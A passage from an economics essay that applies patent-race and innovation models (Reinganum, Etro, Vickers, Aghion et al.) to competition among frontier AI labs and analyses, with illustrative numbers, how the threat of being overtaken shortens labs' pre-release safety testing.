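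These numbers, and those in the table, illustrate the model and are not Reinganum's own.

| | New unit cost 40 (small step) | New unit cost 10 (drastic step) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value of the leader's position without a challenger | 6,100 | 13,940 |
| Value of the leader's position with a challenger | 3,500 | 6,450 |
| **Leader's success rate without a challenger** | **0.145** | **0.315** |
| **Leader's success rate with a challenger** | **0.275** | **0.690** |
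| Challenger's success rate | 0.263 | 0.701 |
| Average years until someone succeeds, without a challenger | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Average years until someone succeeds, with a challenger | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Leader's chance of winning against the challenger | 51% | 49.6% |

With the drastic step, the leader chooses a pace of 0.690 and the challenger 0.701, which is Reinganum's result. But the leader would have chosen only 0.315 without the threat, so the threat more than doubles its pace, an effect far larger than the gap between the two firms. Both firms work so fast that the race lasts about nine months on average, and the old profit the leader protects over that time is small compared with the 20,250 that winning is worth.

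In this market, the challenger starts to outspend the leader once the new unit cost falls below about 26, before the invention becomes drastic at 20 or less.

A very small improvement can have the same effect. If the new unit cost were 55, the challenger's rate would be 0.109 and the leader's 0.099. Because the prize is so small, the race is slow, and the leader can expect several more years of its old profit. Without a challenger, the leader's rate would be only 0.044. In all three cases the threat makes the leader much faster, although which firm spends more varies.

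Even a weak challenger can make the leader speed up. Suppose the challenger's success rate in the small-step race were fixed at 0.05, so that it would need 20 years on average working alone. The leader would still raise its own rate from 0.145 to 0.19, because it would lose so much if the challenger won, even though the challenger probably won't.

If OpenAI spent more on research than Anthropic, that would fit Reinganum's prediction for large improvements, but Anthropic could still be working twice as fast as it would without OpenAI.

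### When the leader moves first

Answering Gilbert and Newbery's point about the order of moves requires a model of uncertain invention in which the leader moves first. Etro analyzed one in *Innovation by Leaders* (2004). The leader commits to a level of research before its challengers choose theirs, and the outcome depends on whether more challengers can join.

Suppose first that the number of challengers is fixed, perhaps because nobody else can afford to join. In this kind of race, each firm does more research when its rivals do more, because faster rivals make the firm's present position less valuable. A leader that moves first can therefore slow the race by committing to less research than it would otherwise do. The challengers then do less too, and the leader keeps its old profit for longer. Etro finds that the leader may do no research at all.

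Now suppose anyone can join the race by paying a fixed cost. If the leader holds back, new challengers join until one more couldn't make a profit. The total rate of research stays the same whatever the leader does, so it can't prolong its old profit by going slowly. The replacement effect disappears because the leader's choice no longer depends on how much it earns from its old product, and the leader does more research than any challenger.

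The result depends on the order of moves. If all firms choose at once and entry is free, the leader does no research. Each extra challenger gives the leader a reason to work faster if it is in the race, but also makes joining less worthwhile. The leader gains less from winning than the challengers do, so it is the first firm for which joining isn't worth the fixed cost.

The drastic step from the example shows all of these cases. The figures are again only illustrative, and those for free entry assume that each firm pays 2,250 to join the race.

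| | Leader's success rate | Each challenger's success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| No challenger | 0.32 | – |
| One challenger, both choose at once | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| One challenger, leader chooses first | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Free entry, all choose at once | 0 | 0.90 |
| Free entry, leader chooses first | 1.01 | 0.90 |

A leader that moves first against a single challenger cuts its rate from 0.69 to 0.61. This is the calming effect Etro describes, but the new rate is still almost twice that of a leader with no challenger. Among leaders that move first, the one facing free entry works the fastest.

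Etro concludes that if leaders move first, a market in which the same firm keeps winning may be very competitive, because the pressure of entry keeps the leader working. A market whose leaders are constantly overtaken must then have some barrier to entry. If all firms choose at once, the opposite is true. He says that data are needed to determine which assumption fits a given industry.

His free-entry result also requires the leader to move first. If a challenger moves first instead, it does the most research and the leader stops doing research.

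Frontier AI development looks more like a race with a fixed number of challengers, because joining is extremely expensive. Etro warns that his free-entry result is a good approximation only when the fixed cost is small and there are many firms. When the fixed cost is high and the existing profit is large, he can't rule out that the leader does less research than its followers.

A leading AI lab might therefore gain from publicly committing to go more slowly, if its rivals believed it and slowed down in response. But labs do most of their research in secret, so rivals would find it hard to check whether the leader had kept its commitment. If they don't believe it, the leader is back to choosing at the same time as they do, with the higher rate of 0.69.

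### What the faster pace depends on

The table's large effects come partly from the assumption that firms pay for research as they go. Vickers compares two earlier models of races between identical firms. In one, by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, firms pay running costs until somebody wins, and each firm does more research when it has more rivals. In the other, by Glenn Loury, firms pay for all their research at the start, and each does less when it has more rivals. A firm that pays up front saves nothing if a rival wins early, so additional rivals make research less worthwhile.

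Suppose the leader in the small-step example has to pay up front, with costs that again lead it to choose a success rate of 0.145 when it has no challengers. With one challenger that faces the same costs, it chooses 0.173, so the threat still speeds it up, but by much less than before. With many challengers whose combined success rate is 1, it chooses 0.108, which is slower than with no challengers. If it had running costs instead, the same challengers would lead it to raise its rate to about 0.35.

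AI labs pay for research in both ways. They reserve chips up front, but can usually decide later whether to use them for research or for serving customers. If customers want more than the lab can supply, each chip used for research means fewer sales, which works like a running cost. A lab with idle chips has already paid for them, so it may as well use them for research whether or not a challenger is close.

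Reinganum's model also assumes that past research doesn't matter. A firm that has worked on the invention for five years has the same chance of success tomorrow as one that started today with the same budget. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that no firm in such a model can ever pull ahead, so competition stays vigorous until the end. The assumption is unrealistic for AI, where labs build on their earlier code, data and failed experiments. An AI lab with a large head start might feel safe enough to slow down, which a firm in Reinganum's model never could.

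Reinganum also assumes that each firm's luck is independent of the other's. Vickers shows that when rivals' luck is perfectly correlated, the race is much like one with no uncertainty. Suppose two labs are testing the same idea for training a model, and nobody knows whether it works. If it does, the lab with more chips and people will probably get there first, which is closer to the auction. The leading labs train similar kinds of models and hire from the same pool of researchers, so assuming independent luck probably makes their race look more like a lottery than it is.

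The model also gives the invention only to the winner, so it leaves out the case where the challenger is certain to match the leader and the threat of entry reduces research.

The success rate represents only research speed. A firm in the model starts selling as soon as it succeeds, so the model includes no delay between invention and release, such as time for safety tests.

Finally, the model has only one invention, and winning it ends the threat. The leader in the small-step example values winning at 9,000 because it would then earn 900 a year forever. Reinganum (1985), in *Patent Races with a Sequence of Innovations*, dropped this assumption, so the winner earns its monopoly profit only until somebody makes the next, better invention. This lasting threat reduces the value of both winning and the leader's present position. The leader then speeds up only if its present position loses more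 value than winning does.

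## Repeated races: when a leader is overtaken and when it can slow down

A lead in AI is a source of profit only until another lab has a better model. Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, the published version of her 1985 paper on repeated inventions, models this kind of temporary lead. In the model, all firms are equally good at research, and whoever makes the next invention becomes the incumbent. The old incumbent joins the challengers, who earn nothing.

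The replacement effect makes the incumbent spend less than each challenger at every stage, as it did in the race for a single large invention. Reinganum links this result to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction, in which a firm holds a monopoly for a while and then loses it to a more inventive challenger.

Her series of inventions eventually ends. She finds that being the incumbent is worth more when fewer inventions remain, but Vickers objects that this result depends on a technical assumption that keeps the incumbent doing at least some research. He drops the assumption and considers a series that never ends, in which every invention brings the same yearly profit. The incumbent then does no research, because making the next invention would leave it with the same profit and the same challengers as before.

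Suppose the costs are the same as in the single-invention example (10,000 times the square of the success rate per year, with a 10% discount rate), and each new leader earns 2,025 a year until another firm replaces it. A single challenger chooses a success rate of 0.23, so a lead lasts about 4.4 years on average. With five challengers, each chooses only 0.13, because a lead is worth less when more firms are trying to end it. But their combined rate is 0.63, which shortens the average lead to about 19 months without making the leader work any faster.

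A leading AI lab is unlikely to stop innovating completely. In Vickers's version, the leader stops because a second invention would earn it nothing extra. In Kiedaisch's model, a leader two steps ahead can charge more than a leader one step ahead, so the leader keeps innovating. A lab whose model is only slightly better than its rivals' has to keep its price close to theirs, so it would probably profit from a second improvement too.

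### What an improvement is worth if the threat never ends

A lasting threat can reduce a leader's effort even when an improvement would raise its profit. Consider a leader that earns 400 a year and could earn 2,025 with a new method. The improvement brings in an extra 1,625 a year for as long as the leader keeps its lead. If r is the discount rate and h is the rate at which rivals overtake the leader, this extra income is worth

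1,625 / (r + h).

With a discount rate of 10%, the value falls quickly as the threat grows:

| Rate at which rivals overtake the leader, per year | Value of the improvement to the leader |
|---|---:|
| 0 (nobody ever does) | 16,250 |
| 0.5 | 2,708 |
| 1 | 1,477 |

If the research costs 5,000, a secure leader would do it and either of the threatened leaders would not.

This calculation assumes that rivals overtake the leader at the same rate whether or not it improves its product. Suppose instead that the rate is 1 a year if the leader stands still and 0.5 if it improves. The leader's position is then worth 3,375 with the improvement and 364 without it, so the improvement is worth 3,011. That is more than in either of the threatened cases in the table, but far less than the 16,250 it is worth to a secure leader. The improvement would be worth more to this threatened leader than to a secure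 one only if it cut the rate to about 0.02, or roughly once in 45 years.

An improvement can also reduce how much a leader loses when it is overtaken. Suppose rivals overtake the leader at a rate of 0.5 whether or not it has the new method, but afterwards it would still earn 300 a year with the method and nothing without it. This difference raises the value of the improvement by 2,500, to 5,208.

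So a threat speeds the leader up only if the leader's own progress changes how likely it is to be overtaken or how much it would lose if it were, and the change may have to be large. In the single-invention race, the threat roughly doubled the leader's pace because winning ended the threat permanently.

A threatened leader will, however, pay more than a secure one for improvements that only protect its lead. Suppose a new feature would add nothing to the leader's profit of 400 but would cut the rate at which rivals overtake it from 1 to 0.5. A secure leader would pay nothing for it, while the threatened leader would pay up to 303. A lasting threat may therefore push a lab towards matching its rivals' features and away from expensive projects that take years to pay off.

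### When the follower gives up

In Reinganum's models, no firm can be ahead in the race for the next invention, but Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races in which one can. Vickers compares this to a running race in which running is painful. A runner who starts far behind may decide that effort is pointless, and the leader can then win without running very fast.

In their model, two firms take turns spending money to move towards a finishing line. The first to reach it wins a prize, and neither gets its money back. There is no luck, and each firm can see where the other is. If one firm is far enough ahead, the other spends nothing, because it knows the leader would outdo any effort worth making. The leader then moves at the pace it would choose without a rival. If the firms start close together, whichever moves first makes one large effort to get safely ahead, and the other gives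 up.

A firm can be "far enough ahead" to deter a rival that is closer to finishing if it values the prize more, is more patient or is better at research. In the earlier auction example, the incumbent valued the invention at 856 and the challenger at 711. If both firms discount the future equally and progress rises with the square root of spending, Vickers's formula implies that this incumbent could have almost 10% further to go than the challenger and still make it give up.

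A follower may stay out of a race even when it could win by luck. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* includes a model in which a firm's chance of success grows with its experience, and the market is too small for both firms to profit if both keep going. The firm that starts first will be the first to have enough experience to make staying in worthwhile whatever its rival does. The later firm foresees this, so it never enters, even if it would have started only a day behind.

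In both models, a challenger with no chance of getting ahead does not affect the leader's pace. A lab with a long lead could therefore slow down, even if several rivals were still working on similar AI systems.

### How a follower can get past

Fudenberg and colleagues then show two ways a follower can pass the leader, and the chance of passing gives it a reason to stay in the race.

In a two-stage race, a firm has to make a preliminary discovery before it can start on the final product. A less experienced firm may make this discovery first and take the lead in a single step. Depending on the costs and chances of success, the firm now behind may drop out immediately, keep trying for a limited time or stay in until the end. An AI lab could make a similar jump if it found a new training method that made its rivals' experience with the old one much less valuable.

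Hidden progress can also keep firms racing. Suppose each firm can take zero, one or two steps in each period, and sees its rival's move only at the end of the period. Two steps cost more than twice as much as one. A leader that takes one step to save money may then find that a rival has caught up.

For example, let the prize be 100, and let one step cost 10 and two steps 24. The leader is one step from the finish. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and they have equal chances if they are exactly level. By the paper's method, the firms move at these speeds:

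| Follower's position | Leader's average steps per period | Follower's average steps per period |
|---|---:|---:|
| Level with the leader | 2 | 2 |
| One step behind | 1.52 | 0.56 |
| Two or more steps behind | 1 | 0 |

A leader with no rival would also take one step per period. When the follower is one step behind, both firms randomize their moves. If the leader always took one step, the follower would always take two and draw level. If the leader always took two, the follower would quit, and the leader would be wasting money on the second step. So the leader takes two steps 52% of the time, and the follower tries to catch up 28% of the time.

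If the firms could observe each other twice as often, the gap at which a follower gives up would be half as large. With continuous observation, a follower would give up at any gap. Frontier labs do much of their work in secret, which in this model keeps the race going. If they regularly disclosed how capable their internal models were, the leader might feel able to slow down, but followers might also drop out and leave the leader with a monopoly.

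Vickers gets a less extreme result when each stage of research takes an uncertain amount of time. The first firm to finish a given number of stages wins. A firm with one stage left makes the most effort when its rival also has one left. Its effort falls to 57% of that level when the rival has two stages left, and to about a quarter when the rival has three. Followers also reduce their effort but don't stop. A firm with one stage left wins about 80% of the time against a rival with two.

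Firms in this model don't discount the future, so a leader without a rival would have no reason to hurry. A leader hurries only because a rival threatens it, and that threat weakens as the rival falls further behind.

These races have only one prize, so followers give up more easily than they would in AI. OpenAI takes in billions of dollars a quarter while in second place, so a lab can have good reason to keep training new models even if it doesn't expect to take the lead.

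### Close races and the inverted U

Some economists assume that a follower must match the best technology before it can compete for the lead, which *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) describes as "step-by-step" innovation. Under this assumption, firms have the strongest reason to innovate when they are neck and neck, because getting ahead lets them escape competition with an equal.

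Philippe Aghion and four co-authors used this idea in 2005 to explain why innovation might rise and then fall as competition increases, forming an inverted U. On the rising side of the curve, an absolute monopoly tends to produce less innovation than an oligopoly, a market with a few large firms, according to ITIF's *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation*.

In Aghion et al.'s model, two firms are either level or one step apart. Tougher competition reduces what level firms earn, which gives each a stronger reason to get ahead. But it also gives a follower less reason to catch up, because it would earn less once level. The overall effect depends on how much of the time the firms are level.

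Some invented numbers show how this produces the curve:

- With weak competition, level firms might take five years to produce a leader, and the follower two years to catch up. That makes two innovations in seven years.
- With moderate competition, each step might take two and a half years, or five years for both.
- With fierce competition, one of the level firms might get ahead in 15 months, but the follower might then take ten years to catch up. The two innovations would take more than 11 years.

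The leader in this model does no research while it is ahead because it can't extend its lead beyond one step. If it advanced again, the follower would automatically learn the leader's previous technology. Competition speeds up research only among firms that are level.

In the inverted U, competition means how hard firms fight over customers when their technology is level, not how likely a new firm is to enter. The inverted U therefore doesn't directly show whether a greater threat of entry would speed up a leading lab, but it does suggest that the answer depends on how close the labs are. Distillation makes catching up cheaper, and if that brings labs level more often, it could increase the pressure on the lab that had been ahead.

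### Better research or a better reputation

How hard a leader works also depends on the source of its advantage. Ofek and Sarvary (2003), in *R&D, Marketing, and the Success of Next-Generation Products*, study a market in which firms compete repeatedly to make the best next-generation product. The current leader earns more than its followers. Each firm's chance of leading the next generation is its share of total research effort, adjusted for any advantage the current leader has.

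If the leader is better at research than its followers, each dollar it spends adds more to its chance of winning, and it generally spends more than any of them. If its research is twice as effective as that of each of its four followers, Ofek and Sarvary's formulas imply that it spends two and a half times as much as each follower and keeps the lead for 2.25 product generations on average, compared with 1.25 if it had no advantage. If its advantage grows very large, it starts to spend less, because even a small effort almost guarantees success.

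A leader with a better reputation wins some customers however little it spends on research, so it spends less than its followers. If its advantage is small, the followers spend just enough extra to cancel it out, and every firm has the same chance of leading next time. If the advantage is larger, the leader spends nothing on research and is still the most likely to win. If it is very large, the followers spend nothing on research either.

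Adding followers can make the leader spend either more or less. In the following figures, spending is a multiple of the extra profit a leader earns in each generation, and firms value profit one generation later at 70% of the same profit today.

| Leader's research advantage | Leader's spending with one follower | Leader's spending with ten followers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% more effective than a follower's | 0.18 | 0.10 |
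| Three times as effective | 0.20 | 0.23 |

When there are more followers, the winner of a race can expect to lose the lead sooner, so winning is worth less. A leader with a slight advantage therefore spends less on research, while one with a large advantage still gains enough from each extra dollar that it spends more. With no followers, the leader would keep its position without doing any research, so the first follower always speeds up the leader's research.

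A lab that uses its own models to do research has an advantage in research ability, at least until its rivals have equally useful models. A trusted name and established relationships with large customers work more like reputation. Anthropic probably has some of both advantages, which affect its research in opposite directions. Ofek and Sarvary also find that when firms can advertise, the leader spends more on advertising and less on research than its follower, because its product is already easier to sell.

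### How often the lead in AI changes

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, counts 17 changes in the capability lead between February 2024 and June 2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks. The count ends before OpenAI launched GPT-6. Extrapolating at the same rate gives a total of about 20 by the end of November.

This record is strong evidence that challengers have not given up. If one lab had been far enough ahead to discourage the others, it would have kept the lead for much longer. The changes in the lead also suggest that a lab can overtake the leader quickly, either through hidden progress or a better method, or because the labs are so close that almost any new model is enough.

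The number of lead changes is much weaker evidence about whether fear of losing the lead makes a lab work faster. In Reinganum's model, the leader loses its position often because it spends less than its challengers. In another of Vickers's models, two firms bid for one invention after another, and the lead alternates if their combined earnings are higher when the one behind wins. The firm that has just won then spends nothing in the next race. But the lead could also change often if several equally good labs were all working as fast as they could.

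To tell these cases apart, we would also need to know how often the leader beat its own best model. If four labs were equally likely to produce the next record-breaking model, the leader would produce it a quarter of the time, and the lead would change the other three-quarters. With seventeen changes of lead, we would then expect the leader to have beaten its own record about six times. If it did so much less often, it might be spending less than its challengers, as Reinganum predicts.

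Release schedules could produce the same pattern. Two labs might improve their models at the same steady pace and each release one every 14 weeks, seven weeks after the other. Each new model would be slightly better than the last, so the lead would change every seven weeks even if the labs ignored each other. If both released half as often, the lead would change half as often, with no change in research speed. A lab may also have a better model that it hasn't released, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the lab with the best public model may not be furthest ahead in research.

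In Vickers's model of repeated races, fierce competition over customers can help one firm become more and more dominant, while gentler competition can lead firms to take turns in front. Anthropic and OpenAI have been cutting prices, which looks like fierce competition, yet the capability lead has kept changing. The model leaves out luck and the ease of copying, which may explain more of these changes than the labs' incentives do.

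A lab that loses the capability lead also loses much less profit than a leader that is overtaken in these models. The lead changed seventeen times in about 28 months, or 7.3 times a year. If each change wiped out the leader's profit, the improvement worth 16,250 to a secure leader would be worth only about 220, and few labs would pay for expensive research. But Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in 2025 while the capability lead was changing every few weeks. Customers don't all switch whenever another model does better on tests, so a lab's spending depends on how often it loses their business, which is probably far less than 7.3 times a year.

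## How the fear of being overtaken shortens safety testing

In the models of research races, a firm starts selling as soon as it succeeds. An AI lab with a finished model still has to decide how long to test it, and every week of testing gives a challenger another week to release first.

### When to stop testing

Testing lowers the chance that a model will cause a serious incident, but testers usually find more problems in the first weeks than in later ones. A lab that cares only about its profit will therefore stop testing when another week would cost it more than it would save in expected losses from incidents.

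This example uses invented numbers, so it doesn't show how long any real lab tests. Without testing, a model has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident. After t weeks of testing, the chance is 10% × e^(−t/4), so each week removes about 22% of the remaining risk. An incident would cost the lab $2 billion, and each week of delay costs it $10 million in sales.

At first, testing saves the lab about $50 million a week in expected harm. After 6.4 weeks the saving has fallen to $10 million a week, so the lab stops testing and releases the model with a 2% chance of an incident.

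With a challenger, there is a 5% chance each week that the challenger releases a better model first, which would cost the lab $400 million. This adds an average of $20 million to the weekly cost of waiting, bringing it to $30 million. The lab then stops testing after 2.0 weeks, leaving a 6% chance of an incident.

| | Incident costs the lab $2 billion | Incident costs the lab $4 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
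| No threat | 6.4 weeks (2% risk left) | 9.2 weeks (1% risk left) |
| 5% weekly chance that a challenger releases first | 2.0 weeks (6% risk left) | 4.8 weeks (3% risk left) |

If c is the weekly cost of delay and H is what an incident would cost the lab, the risk the lab leaves after testing is 4c/H. The threat triples the cost of delay, so it also triples the remaining risk, and it shortens testing by 4.4 weeks in both columns. An incident would have to cost the threatened lab $6 billion before it tested for 6.4 weeks again. If an incident cost $2 billion and the challenger's weekly chance rose to 10%, the lab would release the model without any testing.

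A secure leader loses less by delaying a new model than a newcomer would, because customers keep paying for the old model while they wait. Economists call this the replacement effect. If the new model would earn $25 million a week and the old one already earns $15 million, a week's delay costs the leader only $10 million. A newcomer with no other product would lose the full $25 million, so it would test for only 2.8 weeks.

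As with research, the threat shortens testing only if releasing sooner would prevent some of the loss. If the challenger would take the same customers regardless of when the leader released, the leader would still test for 6.4 weeks.

A lab can also test faster by running more tests side by side. If the risk then fell with e^(−t/2), the threatened lab would test for 2.4 weeks and leave a 3% risk, which is half the risk it left before, with less than half a week's extra delay. A secure lab with the faster tests would stop after 4.6 weeks with a 1% risk, so a lab can test for less time and still release a safer model.

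### When the rival faces the same choice

The challenger in this example releases at random, but a real challenger also has to decide how long to test. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose when to deploy an AI system.

The model has two periods. Each firm's system may be unsafe, and an unsafe system causes a catastrophe as soon as the firm deploys it. A firm can deploy in the first period, learn whether its system is safe, and withdraw it if it isn't. Or it can spend the first period on private tests and decide in the second whether to deploy. The tests never flag a safe system as unsafe, but they may miss an unsafe one.

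A lone firm provides the benchmark. Let λ be the chance that its system is unsafe, L the cost of a catastrophe to the firm, β the chance that tests catch an unsafe system, and δ the weight of the second period relative to the first. A safe system earns a profit of 1 per period. If both options are profitable, deploying at once rather than testing first changes the firm's expected profit by

(1 − λ) − λL + δλ(1 − β)L.

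The first two terms are the expected profit in the first period. The last term is the value of discovering, through deployment, dangers that the tests would have missed. Because of this value, even a firm with no rival may deploy a system that it expects to lose money on at first.

Suppose a safe system earns $1 billion per period, a catastrophe costs the firm $9 billion, tests catch 80% of unsafe systems, and both periods count equally. The lone firm deploys at once if the chance of danger is below 12%, tests first if it is between 12% and 36%, and never deploys if it is above 36%. If the tests caught fewer than half of unsafe systems, the firm would skip them and either deploy at once or never deploy.

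The lone firm ignores any harm it doesn't pay for, but it also ignores any benefit to customers that it can't charge for. Choi and colleagues show that these two errors cancel out if the firm's share of the total harm equals its share of the total benefit. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the firm earns a third of the benefit, so it should bear a third of the harm. Bearing all of the harm would make it too cautious.

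The same reasoning applies to the stopping rule. Suppose an incident does $20 billion of harm in total, and a week's delay costs the lab and its customers $100 million together. Both figures are ten times what the lab itself would lose, so 6.4 weeks of testing is right for everyone. A threatened lab expects to lose an extra $20 million for each week of delay, and it shortens its tests to keep those sales. But much of that business would go to its rival, so the public would lose much less than the lab.

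### When both firms deploy too early

Two firms split the market equally if they deploy in the same period. A firm that deploys a safe system first keeps more than half of the market after the other arrives. Choi and colleagues suggest several reasons for this advantage, including user data and the cost of switching. They also assume that the two systems' dangers are correlated, because AI developers use similar methods.

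The simplest case has perfect tests, so a firm that waits never deploys an unsafe system. If deploying in the first period would lose money on average, the two firms together do best by waiting. But each also gains from going first. That gain is

δ × (chance that both systems are safe) × (first firm's later market share − ½).

If this gain is larger than the expected first-period loss of a firm that deploys alone, each firm deploys early whatever its rival does. If the gain is between half of that loss and all of it, each firm deploys early only if it expects its rival to. If the gain is less than half of that loss, both wait.

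The table applies these formulas to invented figures. Each system has a 12% chance of being unsafe, the correlation is 0.5, and the profits and costs are the same as before. A lone firm would wait, because deploying immediately would cost it an average of $200 million in the first period.

| Each firm's expected profit over both periods ($ million) | First firm keeps 60% | First firm keeps 70% | First firm keeps 80% |
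|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both wait | 466 | 466 | 466 |
| Both deploy early | 366 | 366 | 366 |
| It deploys early and its rival waits | 349 | 432 | 515 |
| It waits and its rival deploys early | 384 | 301 | 218 |

If the first firm keeps 80% of the market, both deploy early, and each expects $366 million instead of the $466 million it would expect if both waited. If the first firm keeps only 60%, both wait.

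At 70%, both firms may wait or both may deploy, because each prefers to do what it expects its rival to do. Waiting is better if the rival waits (466 against 432), and deploying is better if the rival deploys (366 against 301). Choi and colleagues call the case where both deploy a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. A believable promise to wait would prevent this kind of race. At 80%, a promise wouldn't be enough, because each firm would earn more by breaking it.

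The 80% case is the clearest example of a threat shortening testing, because a firm that would have tested its system if it were alone deploys it untested. But at that market share, competition can change the decision only if the chance of danger is between 10% and about 15%. Below that range, even a lone firm would deploy at once, and above it, even two competing firms would wait.

The result that both firms hurry also depends on how they share the cost of a catastrophe. In the model, a firm with half the market pays half as much if its system is unsafe. That may be reasonable for faulty advice to customers, but a stolen model could do the same damage whatever its owner's market share. If each firm in the 80% case had to pay the full $9 billion, each would expect to lose about $174 million if both deployed early, so only one would deploy early and the other would wait.

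Correlated dangers make a race more likely. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so the firms expect to compete later and have more reason to get ahead now. The effect is small in this example. The market share at which both firms always deploy early is 76% if the dangers are independent and 73% if they are identical.

The size of the first firm's advantage matters more, and in AI it is uncertain. The swing towards OpenAI after GPT-6 suggests that the advantage can be large but brief. Choi and colleagues also count a better model's help with the lab's own research as part of the advantage, though a lab can get that help without deploying the model.

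Neither firm in their model has an older product to sell, so the model leaves out the profit that makes a secure leader willing to wait. It therefore fits two close rivals better than a leader and a newcomer.

A much smaller advantage can start a race if firms pay for none of the harm. Qi (2026) analyzes such a case in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper that hasn't been peer-reviewed. In Qi's model, a system gets better and less harmful the longer a firm develops it. A firm with no rivals releases the system once its value is growing no faster than the discount rate.

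If development closes 63% of the remaining gap to the best possible quality each year and the discount rate is 10%, a lone firm releases its system after 29 months under Qi's formulas. If it has a rival and the first to release gets 60% of the market, the first release comes after less than nine months. The first to release also gets 60% in the table, but the firms there wait because they would have to pay for a catastrophe.

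Qi separates the damage from early release into two parts. Even a lone firm releases too soon because it ignores the harm to others, and competition makes it release even earlier. The model probably understates the danger of rushing to make a system more capable, because it assumes that a better system is always safer.

A rule that makes firms wait a fixed period before release may not help. In Qi's model, a firm has to stop improving its system during the waiting period, so it declares the system finished earlier and releases a worse one on the same date as it would have without the rule. This result wouldn't apply if the firm could still fix the dangers that testers found during the waiting period.

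### Waiting to learn from a rival

A rival can also make a firm wait longer before releasing its system. If the two systems have similar dangers, both firms learn about those dangers from the first release, but only the firm that deployed bears the losses if it goes wrong.

Suppose a firm starts with a 12% chance that its system is unsafe, the correlation between its system's safety and its rival's is 0.5, and its tests catch 75% of dangers. If its own tests find nothing, the chance falls to 3.3%. If its rival's system then proves safe, the chance falls to 1.6%. If the rival's system causes a catastrophe instead, the chance rises to 24%. With a potential loss of $9 billion, the firm deploys only if the chance is below 10%, so it would not deploy after a catastrophe caused by its rival's system.

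Choi and colleagues find that this can lead both firms to wait even when they would earn more by both deploying. For example, suppose the two systems have identical dangers and there is a 15% chance that both are unsafe. Tests again catch 75% of dangers, and the first firm to deploy keeps 60% of the market. If both firms deploy early, each expects $175 million. But if only one deploys early, it expects $10 million and the firm that waits expects $340 million. So both wait, and each expects $130 million.

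Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but it is insufficient only for the firms' joint profit. The public may be better off if both wait. In this example, it is better off if the harm from a catastrophe is more than about ten times the benefit a safe system brings to firms and customers in one period.

A firm may also wait when the dangers of its system are unrelated to those of its rival's. If going first brings little advantage, it can let its rival take the risk and hope to have the market to itself if the rival's system fails.

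Better tests make waiting more useful, but they also leave less to learn from a rival. If the firm's tests caught 95% of dangers, a clean result would leave only a 6% chance that its system was unsafe, even after its rival's had failed. The firm would deploy anyway, so it would have no reason to let its rival go first, and the fear of missing out could drive its decision. Choi and colleagues find that in most cases, improving the tests can make a race more likely at first and less likely later.

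A leading lab probably learns from a challenger's release, since customers and outside researchers may quickly find common faults or ways around the challenger's safeguards. But the model assumes that one period of use reveals everything, and a few weeks without an incident are only weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. If rivals can overtake a lab within weeks, it may not be able to wait long enough to learn about the worst dangers.

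### Reputation and liability

One objection is that a leading lab should test for longer than a challenger because an incident would hurt it more. It has more customers and a better reputation to lose, and more money for victims to claim.

But a larger lab also loses more by waiting. If the threatened lab in the first example were twice as large, an incident might cost it $4 billion, a week's delay $20 million, and a challenger's earlier release $800 million. It would still test for 2.0 weeks, because all three costs have doubled. Leadership makes a lab more careful only if it raises the cost of an incident proportionally more than the cost of delay.

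That could happen if customers chose the leader mainly because they trusted it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews economic research on what makes firms take care. Reputation can encourage firms to make safer products even when customers can't judge safety directly, but it works less well when there are more firms or their products are more alike. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it didn't fund this research.

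A threat of entry can also reduce how much an incident would cost a lab. Suppose half of the $2 billion cost is future profit from customers who would leave. If the lab expects a challenger to take half of those customers anyway, an incident costs it only $1.5 billion. The lab then tests for 0.9 weeks instead of 2.0 and leaves an 8% risk of an incident.

Labs also share part of their reputation. Trout compares a serious AI accident to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which damaged the whole nuclear industry's reputation. The lab that caused such an accident would bear only part of the damage, and a careful lab could suffer for a rival's mistake. Labs therefore have less reason to test than they would if each lab's reputation depended only on its own conduct.

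Liability works more directly because it makes the lab pay its victims. In the first example, raising the cost of an incident from $2 billion to $4 billion adds 2.8 weeks of testing whether or not there is a challenger. But a lab can't pay more than it has. If an incident does $500 billion of harm and the lab can pay at most $100 billion, the other $400 billion doesn't affect its decision.

Insurance could strengthen liability if insurers charged careless labs more. Trout estimates that a single company can buy no more than about $20 billion of cover, and says existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure. In 2025, he thought a sudden $20 billion bill would probably bankrupt most AI start-ups. Anthropic has since grown too much for this to be a good guide to its finances, but a large enough disaster could still cost more than it could pay.

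An accident that bankrupts a company also ends its future profits, which gives the company another reason to avoid one. Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this incentive can make a firm more careful than the law requires. The effect reverses if the firm is more likely to fail from low profits than from an accident, because it then cuts safety spending to survive. By this reasoning, OpenAI, which is making large losses, may have more reason to cut testing than Anthropic does.

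### Customers who pay for reliability

Some customers will pay more for a model that works reliably, which gives the lab another reason to test. If each week of testing also increased the model's value to the lab by $5 million through higher sales, the net cost of each week's delay would fall from $30 million to $25 million, and the threatened lab would test for 2.8 weeks instead of 2.0.

Competition could strengthen this effect. Trout describes models in which firms with very similar products compete on safety to win each other's customers, and may take more care than is worthwhile. A leading lab that feared losing business customers might test its model's reliability more thoroughly than a monopolist would.

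This works only if customers can tell which model is safer. Trout notes that firms tend to take too little care when customers can't see how safe a product is. Customers can check whether a model writes working code, but most can't check whether it would behave badly in a rare situation. An independent tester or insurer could help by publishing its assessment.

A lab pays roughly the same to test a model whether the model has a million users or a hundred million. If a challenger takes some of its customers, the lab has less revenue to cover that cost. Trout reports that in some economic models, more competition leads firms to spend less on this kind of safety work.

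### Harm to people who aren't customers

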